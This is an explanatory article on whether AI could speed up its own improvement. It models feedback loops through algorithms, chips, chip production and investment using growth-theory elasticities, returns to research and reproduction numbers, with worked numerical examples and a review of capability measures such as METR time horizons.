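# Can AI systems speed up their own improvement? Feedback between AI, algorithms, chips and investment

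## How AI takes part in making better AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the research that leads to better AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give new models to their own researchers, often before releasing them to the public, and the researchers use them to write code, run experiments and sort training data. AI also helps engineers design the chips on which it runs, and revenue from AI helps pay for more chips. In each case, better AI helps produce still better AI. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this feedback will make progress speed up by itself, or whether new ideas will become harder to find faster than AI adds research effort.

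### What goes into a better model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts text or solves problems well. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Training also needs data and a recipe, which covers the design of the network, the choice and order of the data, and the way trainers reward good answers. Improvements to the recipe raise algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, a company can reach the same capability with a third of the compute.

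Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company uses four times as much training compute for this year's model as for last year's, and its researchers have tripled algorithmic efficiency. The new model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute, so it should be about as capable as a model trained with last year's algorithms and twelve times last year's compute. These figures are realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a language model) has grown about threefold a year. Multiplying the two assumes that better algorithms help small and large models equally, but some of the evidence the paper reviews suggests that large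 models gain more.

Researchers find better recipes mostly by trying things out. Someone has an idea, writes the code, trains a small model with and without the change, and compares the results. Research therefore needs many chips of its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest was experimental compute, used for training that never directly shaped a public product.

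*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. It divides the work of building AI between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get computing power, and research engineers, who write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. One participant from a leading company had used AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Companies also use language models to grade other models' answers, which once required human judgement.

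AI has also made some progress on the scientists' side of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) still describes large gaps in AI's judgement when choosing goals, even though the company's models already wrote most of its code.

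### Four loops

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which better AI can lead to even better AI: software, chip technology and chip production. Cunningham and colleagues add a fourth, through money. The loops differ mainly in the steps they require, and so in how long one round takes.

In the software loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI on the same chips. For example, an AI agent might find that a training program leaves chips idle while they wait for data. It rewrites the program, tests the new version and saves a third of the chip time. The company uses the freed time for a longer training run, which produces a model slightly better at finding such waste. Because this loop requires no manufacturing, a small fix can help within days, though a gain that has to wait for the next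 large training run may take months.

In the chip technology loop, an AI system might find a circuit layout that does more calculations with the same electricity. A manufacturer produces the chip, and an AI company installs it and can then train a larger model or run more copies of its current one. Those copies help with the next layout. A round usually takes a few years from the start of a design to large deliveries.

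The chip production loop increases the number of chips, even if their design stays the same. AI helps to plan a factory, schedule its machines and find faults on the production line. The factory then produces more chips, which run more AI systems, which help with the next factory. Much of this work is physical, and Forethought points out that AI could take over all of it only with robots that can build chip factories. An advanced factory takes several years to build and equip, so this is the slowest of the four loops.

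The investment loop doesn't depend on AI helping to improve chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker, for which customers pay $20. The owner spends the surplus on more chips, using some to serve more customers and others to train a better model, whose work is worth more. Each round of the loop takes perhaps one to three years because building data centres takes time, but investors can shorten it by paying in advance. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already cover most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. The loop therefore depends largely on investors' expectations, and it could stall if they change their minds, even without a technical setback.

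### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published a paper on how machines could keep improving machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

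Even if a machine can design a better one, Good's argument leaves out how much better the new machine will be and how much work the design will take. If every improvement needs twice as much thought as the one before and makes the machine only slightly better at thinking, the improvements continue but come more and more slowly. Good implicitly assumed that ideas do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.

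*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centres on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky quotes a premise from the philosopher David Chalmers that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. To show why the size of the return matters, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called *k*. There was feedback whether *k* was above or below one, but while it was below one, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little. At *k* = 1.0006, the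 level doubled every two minutes and would have kept doubling.

It is much harder to say where AI would fall, and Yudkowsky gives arguments both ways. Many computing problems need exponentially more calculation for each equal step in performance. If improving AI is like this, an AI that reinvests its gains would soon get almost nothing back. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before, so large gains in intelligence need not take exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky leans towards an intelligence explosion, but both arguments are analogies, and neither measures the returns to AI research.

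### Feedback, automation, acceleration and infinity

Discussions of the subject often run four different claims together. Cunningham and colleagues separate them.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Today's output becomes part of tomorrow's input. Most technologies have this: better steel makes better machine tools, which make better steel. |
| Full automation of research | AI can do all the research that people do, at no greater cost. Companies might still employ people, because of regulation or slow adoption. |
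| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps getting faster although inputs from outside, such as people and chips, have stopped growing. |
| Growth without limit in finite time | Capability reaches infinity by a certain date. |

Forethought gives a simple example of why feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and puts a tenth of that output back. Its input grows by 2 units, or 1 per cent. Later, its input reaches 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, the system puts back 4 units and still grows by 1 per cent. If output has risen to 80, growth is 2 per cent and the system is accelerating. If output has risen only to 30, growth falls to 0.75 per cent, even though the system still puts back a tenth of its output. AI could be doing all the work in any of these cases, so full automation does not guarantee acceleration either.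 Acceleration could also start before full automation if AI makes the remaining human researchers productive enough.

Human population growth once accelerated too. According to Forethought, the population took about 140 years to double from 800 million in 1760, and the next two doublings took 60 and 40 years. Growth has slowed since, and Forethought expects any accelerating process to slow as it nears a physical limit.

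The claim that growth could become infinite in a finite time is stronger still. If one doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is mathematically possible, but it could not happen in a real data centre. Growth can also accelerate without approaching infinity in a finite time, for instance if the doubling time falls from twelve months to ten and stays there. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, while Toner and colleagues use it for any extremely rapid growth that builds on itself.

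Writers disagree more about the meaning of "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. The widest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most of the history of toolmaking. Anthropic applies the phrase only to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened. Other writers define it by the feedback or the acceleration and allow people to remain involved. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects no single recognisable event and says that in an important sense the process has already begun. The narrower definitions all describe AI that develops better AI, which is in turn better at developing AI. They differ over how much of the work people may still do, so it can be true under one definition that recursive self-improvement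 is already happening and under another that it may never happen.

### Two kinds of elasticity

Economists describe the strength of a feedback loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If a bakery takes on 10 per cent more bakers and bakes 5 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 10 per cent more bread brings in 8 per cent more revenue (an elasticity of 0.8), then 10 per cent more bakers raise revenue by 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop in the same way, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. For example, the software loop would be weak if much better algorithms barely improved AI's ability to do research.

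The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In most recipes, a cook who runs short of butter can use margarine instead, but extra bakers can't replace an oven. In a bakery with a single oven, the tenth baker adds very little bread and the twentieth adds none.

A company can copy AI researchers, but how much this speeds up research may depend on whether extra researchers can make up for limited experimental compute. Perhaps a million AI researchers could think harder about each experiment and run fewer of them. Or perhaps every promising idea needs its own large test, and the researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. In that case, the elasticity of progress with respect to AI labour would fall as the labour grew, and a feedback loop that began strongly could weaken.

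### Measuring capability

Checking whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale for measuring it. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) works poorly because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in one statistical framework. It estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the framework can compare models that never took the same test.

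The research institute Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this method. The index's zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an advance as one from 140 to 150. When the index came out, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of the task time horizon.

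The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to those benchmarks, and a single score doesn't show whether a model is good across the board or much stronger in some areas than others. The score can also fail to reflect what an employer would care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the institute's standard for employees.

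The task time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, have AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimate how the agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. Because this is human working time, o3 may finish or fail such a task much sooner.

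People can easily read too much into this unit because it is so simple. METR (2026) estimates that the error is usually about a factor of two in either direction, and larger for the strongest models because there are too few tasks hard enough to test them. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. On tasks where the model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

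AI models' weak spot in AI research is judgement. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model's long time horizon on tasks that a program can check therefore does not show how well it would choose a research direction.

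### Where evidence can come from

No one can yet measure the strength of a full feedback loop from the outside, so researchers study its parts. Growth theory gives the conditions under which progress would accelerate. Historical data on efficiency and research effort provide estimates for those conditions, but they come from decades when people did nearly all the research. Studies of bottlenecks examine whether more research labor speeds progress when other inputs, such as computing power, stay fixed. Controlled tests measure how well AI systems do on research tasks with a clear score, and engineering cases show which of their improvements were put into use. Staff at AI companies can report how much faster they work, though their estimates may be unreliable. Capability scores should show any acceleration, even one caused only by higher spending. Economic data cover the slower loops through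 chips and investment. Forecasters combine all this evidence with their own assumptions.

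## Growth theory for a single loop

Economists modelled ideas becoming harder to find long before anyone applied the model to AI. In the early 1990s, several theories of research-driven growth implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted this, and revised the theory to fit the data. In the revised model, a larger research workforce makes a country richer, but the workforce must keep growing to sustain the country's growth rate.

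### Crowding and harder ideas

Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units,

rate of improvement in A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is the improvement as a proportion of what researchers have already achieved:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as much effort produces twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, it produces only 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as much, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Jones and Williams include this congestion in a model of the whole economy and still find that countries typically do too little research. Copies of a single AI model might crowd each other more than people do if they tend to have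 the same ideas, or less if they share their results perfectly, so an estimate of λ from human researchers may not apply to them.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same effort to 2^(−0.5) = 0.71 times what it was, so the next doubling takes 41 per cent longer. If β were zero, a research team of fixed size could sustain exponential growth forever. The value differs greatly between fields. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 0.2 for the number of transistors on a chip and, if λ is 1, at about 3 for the US economy as a whole.

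For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, research effort must rise fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty. R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so efficiency doubles twelve times while research effort doubles ten times. During steady growth, cumulative research effort doubles as often as current effort does, so Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) can define r as the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

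Doubling effort may not always produce the same number of doublings in efficiency. Forethought argues that it roughly would, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each idea tends to improve efficiency by some percentage. It also points to industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, where costs have fallen by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubled. But these experience curves measure production rather than research, and Forethought itself says its whole analysis could be wrong if this pattern doesn't hold.

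### When AI supplies the research effort

In Jones's model, research effort grows ultimately because the population grows, which the model takes as given. In the software loop, the efficiency gains themselves increase research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If better algorithms let each AI researcher run on half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

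Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency needs two papers, which one AI writes in two months. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, two AIs take three months to write the next six, and four AIs take four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total.

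In the algebra, research effort that rises in proportion to efficiency means putting A in place of R:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage each year.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency lets the chips run twice as many researchers, who together produce 1.52 times as much progress. But ideas are also harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Since 1.52 × 0.71 ≈ 1.07, growth is about 7 per cent faster, and the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, crowding is worse, and the doubled workforce produces only 1.32 times as much progress. Since 1.32 × 0.71 ≈ 0.93, the next doubling takes about 7 per cent longer.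 If the first doubling takes 100 days, these small differences compound as follows.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the 2nd doubling | 93 days | 107 days |
| Length of the 10th doubling | 54 days | 187 days |
| Time for 5 doublings (a 32-fold gain) | 437 days | 577 days |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 747 days | 1,393 days |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 1,120 days | 4,180 days |
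| Time for unlimited doublings | 1,493 days | never |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink from 100 days to 93, then 87 and so on, and add up to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 1,493 days. The model therefore allows unlimited doublings within about 15 times the first doubling time. Early on, the two cases would be hard to tell apart. The first three doublings would take 100, 93 and 87 days in one case and 100, 107 and 115 in the other, and errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide the difference.

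Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slowed much further. Its calculation leaves out crowding, and this omission makes any departure from r = 1 have a larger effect. With r = 1.2, for example, each doubling would take 11 per cent less time than the one before if there were no crowding, instead of 7 per cent less. So r determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ.

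### Limits to the accelerating case

No real data centre could follow the accelerating case to its end. If a training run takes 10^26 calculations today, then after 80 doublings of efficiency, which the model allows by day 1,487, a run that reached the same capability would take about 80 calculations, fewer than it takes to average a hundred numbers. Training must take some minimum number of calculations, which limits efficiency. As efficiency approaches that limit, β rises and r falls towards zero. Acceleration ends when r drops below 1, before efficiency reaches the limit.

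It is hard to know how much progress would come before the limit. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans are probably just the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. Such an AI would also most likely need far more computation for its training than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be a lot of room to make training more efficient. These are reasons to think that large gains are possible, but they don't show that r would stay above 1 until those gains were reached.

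The assumption that research effort rises in step with efficiency is also optimistic. Research effort includes experimental compute, and the chips are fixed in this loop. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but doubling efficiency might not allow twice as many useful experiments if new ideas need testing at full scale. Past researchers could look for algorithms that worked only on the larger computers they had just acquired. Forethought points out that researchers with fixed chips would lose this source of new, easy ideas, so returns might diminish faster than they did historically.

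### The loop through AI capability

Cunningham and colleagues split the step from efficiency to research into two: the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and the effect of capability on the search for better algorithms. The two elasticities multiply to give the strength of this core loop. Efficiency also affects its own improvement directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. This is self-feedback, and in the Jones model its strength is 1 − β. With no growth in outside inputs, algorithmic progress accelerates if

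self-feedback + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvement) > 1

In both worked cases the self-feedback is 0.5. The core loop adds λ, which brings the total to 1.1 in the accelerating case and 0.9 in the slowing one. A self-feedback of 0.5 means that past discoveries help with new ones, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate without more research effort. The total doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a change of scale makes capability respond twice as strongly to efficiency, it also makes research respond half as strongly to capability, so the product of the two stays the same.

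The authors also rearrange the condition so that r appears in it:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

If r is 1.2, progress accelerates by itself only if the product of the other two elasticities exceeds 0.83. Suppose that people and AI do interchangeable research work, and that AI's contribution doubles whenever efficiency does. While AI supplies a tenth of the effort, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency adds only 1 per cent to total effort, so the product is 0.1. AI would have to supply more than 83 per cent of the effort to pass the threshold. If the work is not interchangeable, for instance because people still have to choose the experiments, the human part could keep the product low however much AI contributed. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

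### Growth spurts

The elasticities may change over time, so progress may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. One reason is that AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, with 98 used for calculations that AI can make more efficient and 2 for a process that it can't. Each improvement shrinks the 98 units, so they make up a smaller share of the total and improving them further has less effect.

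With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, overall progress speeds up only while the improvable part makes up more than about 94 per cent of the cost. Its share falls to that level when its cost has dropped from 98 units to 30. The total cost has then fallen from 100 units to 32, so efficiency has roughly tripled. After that, progress continues but slows down. Even if AI reduced the cost of the improvable part to nothing, the remaining 2 units would limit the total gain to 50-fold, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

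Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe the same effect in whole economies, where growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones grow. They conclude that this effect can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

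An algorithm may also be close to its limit. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic calculation on a chip. If it already runs at half the chip's theoretical speed, it can at most become twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of a hundred or more and may still have plenty of room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. Kernels are easy to check, so some of the fastest early gains may be in the code with the least room to improve.

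A fixed supply of chips could cause a different problem, because some algorithms help only large models. In an extreme example from the same paper, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or efficiency, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds compute, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. The real relationship is probably less strict. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs.

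### Narrow and broad capability

Faster progress in algorithms may not carry over to other work. The loop requires only the skills that help find better algorithms, such as speeding up a program when a test can measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for acceleration does not depend on broad capabilities, so an AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while progressing much more slowly at managing a project or running a business.

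Broad capability also accelerates only if the effect of better algorithms on it does not weaken too quickly. In the accelerating case, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 7 per cent faster. If each doubling also weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capability by 13 per cent, broad capability grows about 7 per cent more slowly after every doubling (1.07 × 0.87 ≈ 0.93), even though algorithmic progress keeps speeding up.

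A shortage of data could weaken the response in this way. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and more compute might be enough for them to outperform people at improving algorithms too. But many other kinds of work may depend on examples and experience that better algorithms cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would probably still extend beyond AI research to mathematics and much of programming, where answers are also easy to check.

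They admit that dividing capabilities so neatly is a strong simplification, and a narrow acceleration could turn into a broad one. For example, an AI trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples while people are using them, which would help with almost any job.

### Delay and the reproduction number

All the calculations so far assume that better algorithms help research at once. In practice, a company has to test an improvement, build it into a new model, train the model and give it to its researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a model built around a "reproduction number", which works much like *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor example.

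Burtsev compares two effects of a small improvement in AI's research ability. The improvement makes later research more productive, although some of the potential gain is lost in testing and training. It also uses up an idea, which makes further progress harder. The reproduction number is the first effect, after losses, divided by the second. In the Jones model, with research effort rising in step with efficiency, these effects are λ and β, so the reproduction number is r. A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

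The delay doesn't change this threshold, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2, one cycle multiplies a small lead by at most 1.2. If a cycle takes half a year, a company that is 1 per cent ahead of where it would otherwise have been can be at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 per cent ahead a year later. It cannot exceed this limit by adding chips or staff. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise the limit to 2.07 per cent. In general, the lead's maximum growth rate is the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay.

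A fixed delay also rules out infinitely many doublings in a finite time. With a half-year delay, the speed of research always depends on the AI that existed half a year earlier, and that AI has finite ability.

Companies might be able to shorten the delay, however. Forethought suggests that a 30-fold efficiency gain could cut the next training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If every run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually shrink towards zero. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models. Forethought accepts that repeatedly shortening runs might not be compatible with keeping r above 1.

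Burtsev's model also shows why fast progress is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. More money, chips or researchers speed up discovery but also use up the available ideas sooner. In the simplest version of the model, these effects cancel and the reproduction number stays the same. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly with a reproduction number below 1. It could also pass 1 without any visible change, because a lead grows very slowly just above that threshold. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to measure how much each improvement helps produce the next, which a rising benchmark score does not show.

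Burtsev runs simulations that assume a half-year delay and a fixed ceiling on capability. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to get halfway to the ceiling, which Burtsev chose to match expert surveys of when AI will reach human level. Feedback that never pushes the reproduction number above 1 shortens this to 21 years. Somewhat stronger feedback, which temporarily pushes the number modestly above 1, shortens it to 13 years.

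Feedback has a larger effect on later progress. Going from halfway to four-fifths of the way takes 72 years without feedback, 12 years with the feedback that briefly exceeds the threshold, and less than half a year with the strongest feedback Burtsev tries. No data yet show how strong the feedback is or how quickly ideas run out, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. In every simulation, the reproduction number ends up below 1 as AI nears the ceiling. A new approach to AI could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

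Companies can also pass the threshold together even if none of them passes it alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each gains a further 0.3 from the other's discoveries, the pair's reproduction number is 1.1.

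## Growth theory with chips and investment added

Advances in software and chip technology can reinforce each other enough to pass the threshold for acceleration. Better chips let a company run more AI researchers, and better algorithms let the same chips run more AI engineers to design the next chips. A richer economy can also pay for more research of both kinds. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. The paper defines "explosive" growth as growth whose percentage rate keeps rising.

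### An economy with several research sectors

The model has several research sectors, including AI algorithms and computing hardware, alongside the production of ordinary goods and services. Ideas become harder to find in each research sector, but at different rates. The work in every sector consists of many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. The supply of AI workers depends on the number and quality of chips and how efficiently the software uses them.

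Without AI, investment creates only one feedback loop, in which an economy saves part of its output and buys machines that raise output further. But if the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so investment alone can't make growth accelerate. AI changes this because investment can also increase the number of workers, which it can't do when all workers are human.

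In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account of the model for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give the example of AI that can do a fifth of the tasks in every sector. Buying more chips then increases output directly, because AI workers help produce goods and services. It also speeds up research, which makes all later production more efficient and improves the AI workers. Part of the extra output pays for still more chips. Growth becomes explosive if every dollar spent on running AI models eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. For that to happen, the combined feedback through technology and investment has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

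### The condition as a matrix

In a model with one technology, whether progress accelerates depends on a single number. With several technologies, it depends on a matrix of numbers that describe the effect of each technology on each of the others. Each entry is the percentage change in one technology's rate of improvement when the level of another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is above 1.

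The following numbers are invented.

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of software improvement | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Change in the rate of chip improvement | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Suppose first that the two technologies don't affect each other. When software efficiency doubles, its rate of improvement rises to 2^0.8 = 1.74 times what it was. That is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls to 0.87 times its previous value. For chips, it falls to 0.81 times. Both technologies keep improving, but their percentage growth rates keep falling.

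With the cross-links of 0.3, a 1 per cent gain in software and a 0.85 per cent gain in chips raise the rate of software improvement by 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 1.05 per cent, and the rate of chip improvement by 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.90 per cent. Both figures are about 1.05 times the gains that caused them. An eigenvalue is a multiplier of this kind, which applies when the gains are in the right proportion to each other. For a matrix with two rows it takes one line to calculate:

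largest eigenvalue = 0.75 + √(0.05² + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.05

Here 0.75 is the average of 0.8 and 0.7, and 0.05 is half the difference between them. Because the result is above 1, software and chips accelerate together even though each would slow down alone. But the acceleration is gentle. If software efficiency takes a year to double once the two technologies are advancing in step, the tenth doubling still takes almost nine months, and the model reaches infinity only after about 29 years.

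The calculation multiplies the two cross-links, so neither can raise the eigenvalue alone. With links of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the eigenvalue is 0.96 and progress slows down. If better software helped chip design a great deal but better chips did nothing for software research, the product would be zero and the eigenvalue would stay at 0.8. Chips would improve faster than before, but software progress would not speed up.

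As a shortcut, Forethought adds up the returns to research, r, for all the loops involved and expects acceleration if the total is above 1. The invented numbers in the matrix above fit a case where this works exactly. In that case, AI does all the research, and doubling either software efficiency or chip performance doubles the number of AI researchers. The exponent for crowding, λ, is 0.3 in both fields, and the exponent for harder ideas, β, is 0.5 for software and 0.6 for chips. The returns are therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 for software and 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 for chips. Each is below 1, but they add up to 1.1. The shortcut becomes less reliable if better chips help one kind of research much more than the other.

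### Adding money

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model of the software loop in the same way and find that three amounts have to add up to more than 1. The first is the software loop itself. The second comes from spending on training compute and data, which improves models directly. The third comes from spending on experiments and on running AI researchers, which improves the algorithms.

Suppose capability is measured in effective compute, and the software loop has only 0.7 of the strength it would need to accelerate alone. If a 10 per cent more capable model brings in 2 per cent more revenue, and the company's purchases of training compute rise in proportion, this adds 0.2. The same revenue also buys compute for research. If 10 per cent more of that compute brings 3 per cent more algorithmic improvement, and the self-feedback of algorithms is 0.5, this adds 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.5)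 = 0.12. The total is 1.02, just above the 1 needed for acceleration.

The money can be a whole country's income or one company's revenue. A single company can buy many more chips without raising their price much, so its loop may be strong before AI visibly affects national income. If every company tries to do the same, the supply of chips becomes a limit. In principle, money could drive acceleration without help from AI research, if better models raised output enough to pay for the compute that trains much better ones. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slow.

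### From 13 per cent of tasks to a singularity

To apply their condition, Davidson and colleagues need to know the share of income that goes to workers, how fast ideas become harder to find in each technology, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI can do. They take the second from studies of past research. They calculate that if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 13 per cent. Automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 per cent would remove any limit on it.

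The choice of tasks that AI automates also matters a great deal. Ideas for better hardware have become harder to find more slowly than ideas in most fields, so automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. If automation happened mainly in chip design and AI research, an economy could be close to the threshold while most people saw little change in their own jobs.

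In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in the other sectors. Output in the equations becomes infinite within six years, which is called a singularity. In a real economy, that would mean extremely fast growth within a few years. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it does not predict when that will happen.

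Davidson and colleagues say that the approach to infinity could take many decades in an economy just above the threshold. The growth figures at the time would therefore not show that the economy had crossed 13 per cent.

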